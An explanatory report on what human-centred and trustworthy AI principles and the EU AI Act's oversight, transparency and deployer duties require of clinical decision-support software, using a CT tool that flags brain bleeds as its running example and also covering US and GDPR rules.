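# What human-centred AI principles require in clinical and other high-stakes settings

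## What human-centred AI means and what its guidelines ask for

Human-centred artificial intelligence (AI) is designed and judged by how well it serves its users and the other people it affects, and it leaves important decisions under human control. The idea matters most in high-stakes settings, where a wrong decision can seriously harm a person's health, liberty, income or rights. These settings include hospitals, criminal courts, welfare offices and insurers that decide whether to pay for care. A related term, trustworthy AI, means AI that meets a stated list of requirements, such as safety, fairness, transparency and human oversight. Such a system deserves trust, but people may not trust it, and they may trust a system that meets none of the requirements.

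Since the late 2010s, governments, international bodies and research groups have published many lists of AI ethics principles. *Operationalising ethics in artificial intelligence for healthcare* (Solanki, Grundy and Hussain, 2022) draws on a review of 84 AI ethics guidelines that found 11 recurring principles. It is harder to say what these principles require of a particular system in a particular setting than to agree with them, so an example helps.

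### A tool that flags bleeding on head CT scans

A patient comes to an emergency department after a fall and has a CT scan, which takes X-ray slices of the head. The doctors need to know whether there is blood inside the skull, since a large bleed can kill within hours, but the scan joins a queue for a radiologist. Software can analyse each scan as it arrives and, if it calculates a high enough probability of bleeding, move the scan to the top of the queue and mark the suspicious region. The radiologist still reads every scan and writes the report. Software that advises a professional who makes the decision is called decision support.

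Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. As an invented example, suppose the tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and the hospital scans 10,000 heads a year, of which 200 contain a bleed. The tool flags 180 of the 200 bleeds. It also flags 5% of the 9,800 scans without a bleed, which is 490 false alarms. So the radiologists see 670 flags a year, and 73% of them are wrong, even though the tool classifies about 95% of all scans correctly. This happens because bleeds are so rare that 5% of the scans without one outnumber 90% of the scans with one. The hospital can catch more bleeds by lowering the probability at which the tool raises a flag, but this also produces more false alarms.

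An override is a person's decision to replace or reject an AI output. With these numbers, the radiologists should override often, because 490 flags are wrong. A false override rejects a correct output, for instance when a radiologist who has dismissed six false alarms in a row also dismisses a real bleed. The opposite failure is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny. A radiologist may report a bleed that is not there because the software drew a box around something, or may skim an unflagged scan and miss one of the 20 bleeds the software missed. The hospital wants appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Neither a high agreement rate nor a high override rate is evidence of appropriate reliance on its own.

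Explainability is the degree to which a system's output can be explained with reasons that a person can understand and check. The box around the suspicious region is a limited explanation because it shows the radiologist where the region is but not why the software flagged it. Deskilling is the loss of a professional's unaided ability after relying on automation. It would become noticeable when the software was unavailable.

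Human oversight is deliberate monitoring of an AI system by people who can intervene to reduce the risks of its use, and an overseer is a person with that assignment. The radiologist is both user and overseer. A quality manager who reviews the tool's monthly figures oversees it without ever using it. Guidelines sort these positions by their relation to the "loop" of decisions:

- A human in the loop can intervene in each decision, as the radiologist does with each scan.
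- A human on the loop watches the running system and can correct or stop it, without approving each output. If the hospital let the software issue "no bleed" reports by itself for the scans with the lowest probabilities, its radiologists would move from in the loop to on it for those patients.
- A human over the loop, or "in command", decides whether and when to use the system at all.

The meaning of "on the loop" is not quite settled. *A Design Framework for operationalizing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Moreno-Sánchez, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) uses it for users who take part in designing the system, rather than for people who monitor it while it runs.

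Under the European Union's AI Act, the company that develops the tool or places it on the market is the provider, and the hospital is the deployer. The Act attaches specific duties to systems it classes as high-risk, a narrower category than high-stakes.

### Where the idea comes from

The oldest source of human-centred AI is human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, which developed around cockpits and control rooms. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, ranked automation on a scale of ten levels. At the lowest level the person does everything, and at the highest the computer decides, acts and ignores the person. In 1997 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley described two problems that arise between these extremes, "misuse", which is relying on automation too much, and "disuse",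 which is neglecting automation that works. Automation bias is closely related to misuse, and the false override to disuse.

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued that a design can have both high human control and high computer automation. He drew a separate axis for each, because a single scale implies that more automation means less human control. An airbag has high automation and almost no human control, because nobody could react in time. A bicycle has high human control and almost no automation. A digital camera has plenty of both. Its software sets the focus and exposure and steadies the image, while the photographer chooses the shot, sees a preview and can change any setting.

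The argument applies to the CT tool, whose model could run in two different products. One sends out "no bleed" reports without a radiologist's approval. The other reorders the queue, displays the marked region and the probability, and lets the radiologist dismiss a flag with a click. The image analysis is just as automatic in the second product, but the radiologist has far more control. Shneiderman's examples make a good case that high automation and high human control can be combined. Only observation can show whether a radiologist with forty scans waiting at four in the morning actually uses that control.

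A related tradition, socio-technical design, treats the software and the organisation around it as one system. *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (Herrmann, 2024) draws its guidelines from 18 papers, 13 filtered from 795 search results and five found in the reference lists of those 13. Herrmann extracted 44 aspects of human-centred AI from the papers and sorted them into eight groups: transparency, fairness, autonomy, privacy, accountability, variance, benefits and well-being, and safety. Variance means offering users several possible outputs to choose from, on the assumption that any single output may be wrong. The comparison also changes what transparency requires. In the socio-technical view, technical features alone are not enough to explain an AI system's behaviour, and colleagues should help. That seems right in the CT case, where a senior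 radiologist who knows that the tool tends to mistake harmless calcium deposits for blood can explain a false alarm better than a coloured box can.

The third source of human-centred AI is public policy. The European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI, which released draft guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (European Commission, 2019) on 8 April 2019. Much of the field's present vocabulary comes from these guidelines.

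### What four sets of guidelines ask for

The European group held that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. It started from four ethical principles, which are respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (roughly, that people can find out how a system works and why it produced a result). From these it derived seven requirements for AI of every kind:

1. Human agency and oversight: people make informed decisions, and someone is in, on or over the loop.
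2. Technical robustness and safety, including a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
3. Privacy and data governance.
4. Transparency: developers keep systems traceable, and people know when they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.
6. Societal and environmental well-being, which extends to future generations and other living beings.
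7. Accountability, including audits and accessible redress for people whom a system harms.

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, issued six principles specifically for AI in health on 28 June 2021, after consulting 20 experts (WHO, 2021). Under these principles, AI for health should protect people's autonomy; serve their well-being and safety, and the public interest; be transparent, and explainable in terms people can follow; leave identifiable people responsible and accountable for it; include everyone and treat them equitably; and be responsive and sustainable. "Responsive" means that developers and users keep checking, during actual use, whether the system does what its setting needs. The full guidance also covers topics that lists of desirable qualities for AI systems tend to omit. For example, an annex in the International Telecommunication Union's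 reissue, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022), lists questions for hospitals, starting with whether the AI technology is necessary and appropriate. A hospital whose radiologists already read every emergency scan within ten minutes might gain little from a tool that reorders the queue.

Three years later, WHO applied the same six principles to large multimodal models, which take in text, images or other data and generate several kinds of output. Its *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) covers five uses: diagnosis and clinical care, use by patients, clerical work, education, and research. The risks it lists for diagnosis include false or incomplete responses, automation bias, and loss of skills among health professionals. For patients who consult a model themselves, they include manipulation, loss of privacy and less contact with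 clinicians. It also warns health systems against depending on models that their makers may stop maintaining or update only for rich countries.

The change in technology also affects the basic terms. A model that drafts a whole radiology report doesn't give a single yes-or-no answer, so sensitivity and specificity describe only part of its performance. Radiologists override the model by editing its draft, and a missing sentence is harder to notice than a wrong flag.

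Regulators took a narrower approach. In October 2021 the medical device authorities of the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published ten guiding principles for Good Machine Learning Practice. Most concern engineering and evidence. Developers should keep training and test data separate, choose study participants and data that represent the intended patients, follow good software security practice, test the device under clinically relevant conditions, and monitor it once it is in use. Under another principle, where a person works with the device, developers should focus on how the human and the AI perform as a team rather than how the model performs alone. For the CT tool, the relevant measure is therefore how many bleeds radiologists catch, and how fast, with and without the tool, rather than its 90% sensitivity.

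Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues (2025), in *FUTURE-AI*, tried to turn principles into practices. Their consortium, formed in 2021, grew to 117 experts from 50 countries. Over 24 months they used a modified Delphi process, in which experts vote on draft statements, comment, and vote again on revisions. Six small working groups produced 55 draft recommendations, and after eight rounds the consortium approved 30, with less than 5% disagreement on each. FUTURE is an acronym of the six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. A seventh, general category covers matters such as privacy and regulation. Each practice is rated "recommended" or "highly recommended", with separate ratings for research prototypes and for tools meant for patients. Setting up human oversight, for example, is recommended for prototypes and highly recommended for tools meant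 for clinical use.

The four overlap heavily, as this comparison of their main demands brings out.

| Demand | European Commission | WHO | Lekadir and colleagues | Good Machine Learning Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Agency and oversight | Autonomy | Means to check and overrule outputs | Performance of the human and AI together |
| Safety | Robustness, fallback plan | Well-being and safety | Robustness; evidence of clinical benefit and safety | Tests under clinical conditions |
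| Understanding | Transparency | Transparency, explainability | Explainability, defined with end users | Clear, essential information for users |
| Equal treatment | Non-discrimination and fairness | Inclusiveness and equity | Fairness across groups | Representative participants and data |
| Responsibility | Audits and redress | Responsibility and accountability | Named roles; compensation for harmed patients | No separate principle |
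| Environment | Yes | Yes, under "sustainable" | No practice of its own | No |

Some demands appear in only one text. Only the regulators made independent test data a separate principle, and only Lekadir and colleagues have a separate practice on local clinical validity, under which each site should check the tool on its own patients, equipment and workflow, and recalibrate it if performance drops. When the same team sorted the requirements they had found in the literature, they put "human centred AI" under usability, with user engagement, accessibility and efficiency. This is a much narrower idea than the European one, in which human agency comes first and the other six requirements also serve people, so a developer who calls a product human-centred may mean only that clinicians find it easy to use.

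The guideline does make substantial demands on usability, though. Developers should consider automation bias when they collect user requirements and assess it again in tests with real users. They should let people flag errors and overrule predictions. They should also show that the tool benefits patients, clinicians or the hospital compared with the current standard of care, and provide evidence that it does no harm. Lekadir and colleagues suggest a randomised trial for this.

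### From the word "traceability" to a check on the CT tool

Traceability determines whether a hospital can find out anything about its own AI tool. Lekadir and colleagues define it as having mechanisms to document and monitor a tool from development through use. They divide it into six practices: risk management, documentation, quality control of inputs and outputs, periodic auditing and updating, logging, and governance.

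Logging systems should record users' main actions in a way that preserves privacy, along with the data accessed, the AI predictions, the clinical decisions, and any problems that arise. For the CT tool, each log entry would contain a scan identifier, the software version, the computed probability, whether the tool raised a flag, when the radiologist opened the scan, and the final report's conclusion.

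The hospital can run several checks using that log and the invented figures from earlier. The simplest is to track the rate of flags, which should be about 67 per 1,000 scans. If the hospital replaces a scanner and the rate jumps to 120, the images have probably changed in a way that disrupts the software. The hospital can spot this without knowing the true diagnoses. It can also track how often radiologists dismiss flags, which should be around 490 times a year. If dismissals fall to 300 while the number of confirmed bleeds stays flat, radiologists are probably accepting false alarms.

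Missed bleeds are much harder to find. When both the tool and the radiologist miss a bleed, the log records that they agreed. Rereading a random sample hardly helps, because the 9,330 unflagged scans contain only 20 bleeds, and a second radiologist who rereads 500 scans will find about one. Linking the log to later events, such as a repeat scan, a return to the emergency department or a discharge diagnosis, works better, but someone has to plan and pay for the data connection before the tool goes live.

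Small numbers also limit auditing. Lekadir and colleagues ask for a schedule of periodic evaluations, for example "every year". From a year's 200 bleeds, the hospital can estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within about 4 percentage points either way. From a month's 17 bleeds, the margin is about 14 points, so a real fall from 90% to 80% would be hard to distinguish from chance. A hospital with a fifth of the patients would have 40 bleeds a year and would need to pool its results with other hospitals to learn much.

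Under the governance practice, the hospital must then make someone responsible for audits, maintenance and supervision. The clinicians, hospital, developer and manufacturer should agree in advance which of them answers for errors. The hospital also has to choose the sensitivity below which it should switch the tool off, because the guideline does not set one. That choice is partly a medical judgement about how the harm of a missed bleed compares with the time wasted on false alarms.

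### How far hospital research applies the principles

A principle can be widely discussed in papers without being built into software. *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Ihaddouchen, Buijsman and colleagues, 2025) measured something close to this gap. The team searched the literature on AI for hospital inpatients up to December 2023, screened 4,770 records and kept 673 papers that discussed at least one of the WHO's six principles. Two reviewers then coded whether each paper treated each principle in depth or only mentioned it. For equity, a paper that built a method for reducing bias into its model counted as in depth, while one that only called equity "important to consider" counted as a brief mention.

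Of the 673 papers, 558 (83%) treated at least one principle in depth. Only 44 papers developed a specific clinical application, and their profile looks different.

| WHO principle | In depth, all 673 papers | In depth, 44 papers that developed an application |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 283 (42%) | 12 (27%) |
| Well-being and safety | 177 (26%) | 5 (11%) |
| Transparency and explainability | 304 (45%) | 21 (48%) |
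| Responsibility and accountability | 193 (29%) | 3 (7%) |
| Inclusiveness and equity | 333 (49%) | 16 (36%) |
| Responsive and sustainable AI | 39 (6%) | 0 |

Developers still address transparency but rarely address responsibility, probably because they can write code for transparency but not for responsibility. Ihaddouchen and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts deaths in intensive care and displays how the weight of each input changes over time. No comparable feature determines who is liable when the prediction is wrong.

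These figures probably overstate the field's attention to ethics. The reviewers included only papers that discussed a principle, so the percentages leave out every hospital AI paper that ignored ethics. The "in depth" category also includes extended argument, and most of the literature is argument. Of the 673 papers, 583 were descriptive and 23 were experimental. Ihaddouchen and colleagues conclude that the developers acknowledged ethical principles but rarely put them into practice.

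A more charitable explanation for the low scores on responsibility and safety is that the applications were at an early stage. The reviewers graded the 44 applications on a nine-step scale of technical readiness, from identifying a problem to full clinical integration. Thirty-one were at step four or below, 12 had reached model validation, and one had run in real time, outside the clinical workflow. A prototype on a research server has no overseer and no patients to compensate. However, the search found no papers at step seven or above, where leaving out oversight and compensation would start to matter.

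Publishing the principles does not seem to have led papers to discuss more of them in depth. The average paper in the sample discussed 2.0 principles in depth both before and after the WHO guidance of 2021. The number of papers grew from one in 2016 to 277 in 2023, and two thirds of them appeared after the guidance. First authors were in high-income countries for 83% of the papers and in low-income countries for none.

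### The objection that principles are too abstract

Many people who work with these guidelines complain that they are too abstract to act on. Solanki and colleagues argue that very few are specific to healthcare and that most stress adherence to principles without translating them into practices. Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues add that this abstraction leaves it unclear how to build or regulate trustworthy AI. For example, the principle "promote human well-being" does not settle whether the CT tool should catch 90% of bleeds with 490 false alarms or 98% with 2,000. Similarly, a hospital can sign up to fairness without ever comparing the tool's sensitivity across age groups.

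The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt developed the objection further in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). Medical ethics also rests on a few abstract principles, and it works tolerably well. Mittelstadt argued that this is because medicine has things that AI development lacks: a shared aim of serving the patient's interest, a long professional history with its own norms, tested ways of putting principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability. If he is right, the principles contribute least to the success of medical ethics, and software companies that adopt them without these supports are unlikely to get the same results.

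The usual reply is that principles were never meant to be sufficient alone, and that practices and standards supply the content. Solanki and colleagues collected practical measures from the literature and arranged them by stage of work, from data management and model development to deployment and monitoring. Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues took the seven European requirements and worked out what each requires of a medical system for clinicians, patients, healthcare providers and regulators, and what a developer should measure, using heart disease as the example. The 30 FUTURE-AI practices are the broadest attempt so far. The logging example suggests that the reply is at least partly right, because a hospital that followed that one practice would learn things about its CT tool that it could not learn from a statement of principle.

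The other half is still missing, partly because of the way experts reach consensus. In the second round of the FUTURE-AI process, the consortium discarded the recommendations that drew considerable negative feedback, which were mostly those that named specific methods. Later the experts dropped a proposal that third parties should carry out clinical evaluations, because they judged it impractical at scale, especially where resources are short. Both decisions are defensible, since methods date quickly and a rule that suits a university hospital in Barcelona may be useless in a district clinic. But a process that needs 117 people to agree will tend to remove the detail that the critics want, and a regulator, a standards body or the hospital itself then has to supply it. The votes behind the 30 practices also show only that experts from many countries and disciplines think these are the right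 things to do, not that patients fare better in hospitals that do them.

*Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI*, by Goisauf, Cano Abadía and colleagues, argues that following principles cannot guarantee ethical AI. It describes trustworthiness as a relationship between people, institutions and tools, which a developer cannot install as a feature. Five of the article's eleven authors, including Lekadir, also co-wrote FUTURE-AI. The article reports on a two-day workshop of 14 academic experts in 2022, which is thin evidence for such a broad claim, but a list of practices can miss the relationships it describes. A radiologist's grounds for relying on the CT tool include its sensitivity, but also the physicist who tests it after every software update and a manager who has switched it off before.

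## What the law requires of high-risk systems and their overseers

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, turns several of these principles into legal duties, and the strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that an independent body must assess before sale. It is also high-risk under Article 6(2) if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes welfare benefit decisions, credit scoring, health insurance pricing, and uses in policing and the courts.

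The CT tool that flags bleeding falls under the product route because EU medical device law already requires an independent assessment of most software that informs a diagnosis. It may also fall under the other route, since Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, and software that reorders an emergency department's scans comes close to that. This classification affects whether the hospital must tell patients about the tool. In May, the Commission issued the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which includes practical examples to help with such cases.

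### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 covers human oversight, and its duties apply to the provider. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page has five paragraphs.

Under paragraph 1, the provider must design the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The article doesn't define "effectively". A button for dismissing flags would be enough under a weak reading, but a strong reading would require evidence that radiologists catch the tool's errors.

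Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. A provider therefore can't use oversight to excuse a poor model. The aim extends to "reasonably foreseeable misuse". *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the Act's definition as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. If a company sells the CT tool only for reordering the queue, it should foresee that a radiologist may misuse it by starting to skim unflagged scans.

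Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The provider can build them in, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the CT tool, the provider might build in a display of the computed probability and specify that a radiologist must read every scan within an hour, whether or not the tool flags it. The provider can also easily avoid the work itself by writing "a qualified radiologist must review all outputs" in the manual and leaving the hospital to find the radiologist.

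Paragraph 4 contains the core of the article. The provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers are able to do five things:

- Understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies. The radiologists would need to know, for instance, that the tool mistakes calcium deposits for blood.
- Remain aware of automation bias, particularly where the system advises a person who makes the decision.
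- Interpret the output correctly. A probability of 60% on the screen may not mean that 60 in 100 such patients have a bleed.
- Decide not to use the system in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in its operation or stop it, with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For the CT tool, the safe state is the ordinary queue.

The qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" applies to the whole list, and the provider only has to *enable* overseers to do these things. A provider could arguably meet the clause on automation bias with a warning in the training material, even if the warning changed nobody's behaviour. Finding out whether overseers can do what the article assumes takes research on people rather than legal analysis.

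Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing features such as their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a hospital used its cameras to look for a missing patient with dementia, two trained staff members would have to check the match before anyone acted on it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these settings can lead to detention, so the exception removes the second check where people may need it most.

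Article 14 has no two-person rule for medicine. One radiologist is enough for a brain bleed.

### What the hospital must know and do

Overseers depend on the provider for information about the system. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists the minimum contents of the instructions for use. For the CT tool, the hospital would learn the intended purpose, the tested accuracy and how the provider measured it, and any known circumstances that could change that accuracy, such as an older scanner. The instructions must also cover foreseeable risks, the oversight measures, the hardware and maintenance the system needs, and its expected lifetime. The hospital can then compare its own results with the stated sensitivity of 90%.

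Some of the most useful items are conditional. The provider must report the system's performance for specific groups of patients only "when appropriate", and describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". Article 13 requires every high-risk system to be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret the output and use it properly, but it does not require every system to explain its output. Careful testing and a clear manual might provide enough transparency even for a model whose inner workings nobody understands.

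The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the hospital's own duties. The hospital must follow the system's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A junior doctor who needs a consultant's approval to dismiss a flag lacks the authority. A lone radiologist with forty scans waiting probably lacks the support, but the article sets no staffing ratio and leaves the hospital free to organise its own resources.

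As far as the hospital controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. It must also monitor the tool, and if it has reason to think that normal use may endanger patients, it must suspend the tool and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. The article gives no figure for how far sensitivity may fall before this duty begins. The hospital must report any serious incident immediately, first to the provider. Serious incidents include deaths and serious harm to health that the system causes directly or indirectly.

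The hospital must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months. Six months of the CT tool's logs would cover only about 100 bleeds, so a hospital that wants to detect a moderate decline in sensitivity should keep them longer.

The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them applies only to Annex III uses. A welfare claimant would therefore have to be told about the software, but a patient with a head injury might not, unless the CT tool also counts as emergency triage. Consent and data protection laws may fill some of this gap.

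### The position in December 2026

Nobody has to comply with Articles 13, 14 or 26 yet. The Annex III rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026 and those for regulated products a year later. Both dates moved under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council its decision on 29 June. Their presidents signed the regulation on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. (The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, puts the adoption on 29 May, which conflicts with the regulation's own record.)

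| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the Act with product safety law |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission acts limiting duplicated requirements |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older systems intended for public authorities must comply |

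The last row is an exception to a generous grace period. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A version of the CT tool that reaches the market in July 2028 could therefore stay outside the regime for years in a private hospital. This gives companies a reason to rush products out before the deadline and avoid major redesigns after it, even though the software ought to improve.

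The AI literacy duty in Article 4 already applies to hospitals, but lawmakers have softened it. It originally obliged providers and deployers to ensure AI literacy among their staff. They now have to "take measures to support" its development, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Legislators reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies. Until August 2028, the Act therefore requires the hospital to offer radiologists using the CT tool some suitable training, but not to ensure that the person overseeing the tool is competent to do so. Professional and employment law may still require that.

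### Medical devices stay in, for now

How the Act should treat medical devices was part of a larger dispute. Annex I lists the EU's product safety laws in two sections. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A, alongside the product's own law. Most of the Act does not apply to products under Section B, and its requirements take effect only once lawmakers write them into the product's own law. If medical devices had been moved to Section B, Articles 13, 14 and 26 would not have applied directly to the CT tool.

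Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reported that disagreement over Annex I delayed a deal that negotiators had expected in late April 2026. They eventually moved only machinery out of Section A. Recital 17 of the regulation, in the Official Journal of the European Union, still lists the laws on medical devices and laboratory diagnostics under Section A. But in December 2025 the Commission proposed a separate revision of the medical device rules that would move both laws to Section B. If the Parliament and Council accept that part of the proposal, most of this section's hospital example will depend on what the Commission later writes into device law.

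For now, providers must meet the AI requirements in addition to the existing device obligations, according to *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026). They do not need a separate AI assessment, because the body that assesses the device will check the AI requirements in the same procedure. Providers can also include AI risks in their existing risk and quality management.

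To avoid duplicate rules, the regulation also lets the Commission limit particular requirements for AI in regulated products where the law governing the product gives equal or better protection, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall. This power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. The Commission could therefore reduce what the provider must build and disclose under Articles 13 and 14, but not what the hospital must do under Article 26.

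Medical device law already requires instructions for use and measures against use errors, which overlap with much of Article 13. But it has no clause on automation bias, which Article 14 covers, so a Commission act that treated all of Article 14 as a duplicate would be hard to defend. Either the Parliament or the Council could block such an act within three months.

The main official reason for the postponement was that technical standards were late. A harmonised standard is a detailed, EU-recognised technical document, and a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement. A standard for Article 14 could specify how to test whether users notice the tool's errors. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline in August 2025. The first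 standard, EN 18286:2026, covers providers' quality management. Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* that the Commission announced its publication on 19 October 2026. The others were still in development that month.

In the meantime, providers can use guidance such as the guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, but following it does not give them the same presumption. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about how the standards bodies work. Openness matters because the standards will determine much of what "effectively" means, and few patients or nurses sit on the committees that write them.

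### In the United States, independent review can exempt software

American federal law uses human judgement for a different purpose. In the EU, oversight is an extra duty for software that is already under regulation. In the US, a clinician's ability to check the software can take it out of device regulation altogether. Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets it in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance for industry. Software has to meet all four of these criteria:

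1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

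The CT tool doesn't qualify for the exemption because it analyses images, so it is a device however well its output is explained. A program that uses a patient's record to suggest an antibiotic could qualify if it shows the guideline and test results behind the suggestion. Software for patients or their carers can't qualify because the exemption depends on a professional's judgement.

The exemption depends mostly on the fourth criterion, which substitutes explainability for regulatory review on the theory that a doctor who can see the software's reasons will catch a bad recommendation. But the criterion only requires that the doctor be able to review those reasons, and the doctor may not bother. The exemption is therefore safest where checking is quick and the doctor knows the field well, and least safe where a busy generalist receives plausible reasons for a wrong answer.

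In January 2026 the FDA loosened its reading of the third criterion. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. The agency now intends not to enforce device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The old rule could push developers to pad a sensible recommendation with poor alternatives. But under the new approach, developers must judge in advance when only one option is appropriate, and doctors shown a single answer have less reason to stop and compare alternatives.

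### When a score counts as the decision

European data protection law addresses oversight through the rights of the person affected. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions exist for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, with safeguards that usually include the right to have a person review the case. For health data, the exceptions are narrower and require explicit consent or a substantial public interest laid down in law.

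In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked the agency how it had reached the score, it described its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the agency would formally have decided nothing and the bank could not explain the score.

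The same reasoning could apply to medicine and insurance. If a radiologist reads every scan, the CT tool's flags fall outside Article 22, whereas automatic "no bleed" reports would probably fall within it. It is less clear whether the article covers an insurer whose reviewers nearly always follow a program's estimate of how long a patient needs care. The Court set no percentage for "draws strongly", and a high agreement rate can't settle the question on its own.

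Several US states reserve certain decisions for clinicians. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified health professional, not an insurer's software, to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A 2025 Texas law bars firms that review insurance claims from using an automated system to make such adverse decisions, wholly or partly. In Arizona, a medical director must personally review a denial based on medical necessity and may not rely solely on another source's recommendation. Illinois restricts AI in psychotherapy and requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan it generates.

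The insurance laws deliberately restrict the use of software to deny claims while still letting it help approve them. That seems sensible, since a wrong denial can harm a patient's health, whereas a wrong approval costs the insurer money. The laws' weakness is that a clinician can sign a denial without reviewing it properly. California's law sets no minimum time for the clinician's review, so an insurer could formally comply by having a physician confirm a denial every few seconds. Regulators would need records of how reviewers worked to distinguish this from a real review.

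### Who pays when oversight fails

If the CT tool and the radiologist both miss a bleed and the patient suffers brain damage, in Europe the patient can try two kinds of claim.

In a product liability claim, the patient sues the company. The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The patient has to prove a defect, the harm and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence. They presume a defect if it refuses, or if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. The company stays fully liable to the patient even if the radiologist's mistake contributed to the harm, although it may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital.

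The patient may struggle to prove that the tool was defective. If an update had cut its sensitivity from 90% to 60%, the patient would have a strong case. But if the tool worked as its instructions described, this bleed was one of the 20 it misses every year, and a court may well find no defect. The patient then needs a negligence claim under national law against the radiologist or the hospital, and must usually show that the defendant fell below the professional standard. The Commission proposed a directive to ease the burden of proof in fault-based claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

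Because of the delay to the AI Act, Article 14 will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. Until then, a patient in these cases can't cite a failure to meet it as a breach of a mandatory safety rule, but can still cite a breach of existing device law.

American patients mostly rely on malpractice claims, in which courts compare what the doctor did with what a reasonable doctor would have done. In both systems the human overseer is often the easiest person to blame. Logs make this easier, because they can record that a radiologist dismissed a correct flag at 4:12 in the morning, but probably not that forty scans were waiting. Doctors who know this may accept doubtful flags to protect themselves, which would undermine the independent judgement that the law requires of them.

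### Too heavy or too late

Companies have reasonable complaints about the EU regime. A device maker must comply with two long laws at once, without most of the standards that explain how to do so. Legislators conceded that the burden was "heavier than expected". For a small firm, the cost of documentation and assessment may determine whether it launches a product in Europe, and patients lose if a useful tool arrives late or never. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*, a report from a conference of regulatory professionals in Barcelona, describes a panel that wanted simpler rules for healthcare AI, though its members also warned against relying too much on the technology. The new regulation addresses some of these complaints by simplifying paperwork for small and medium-sized companies.

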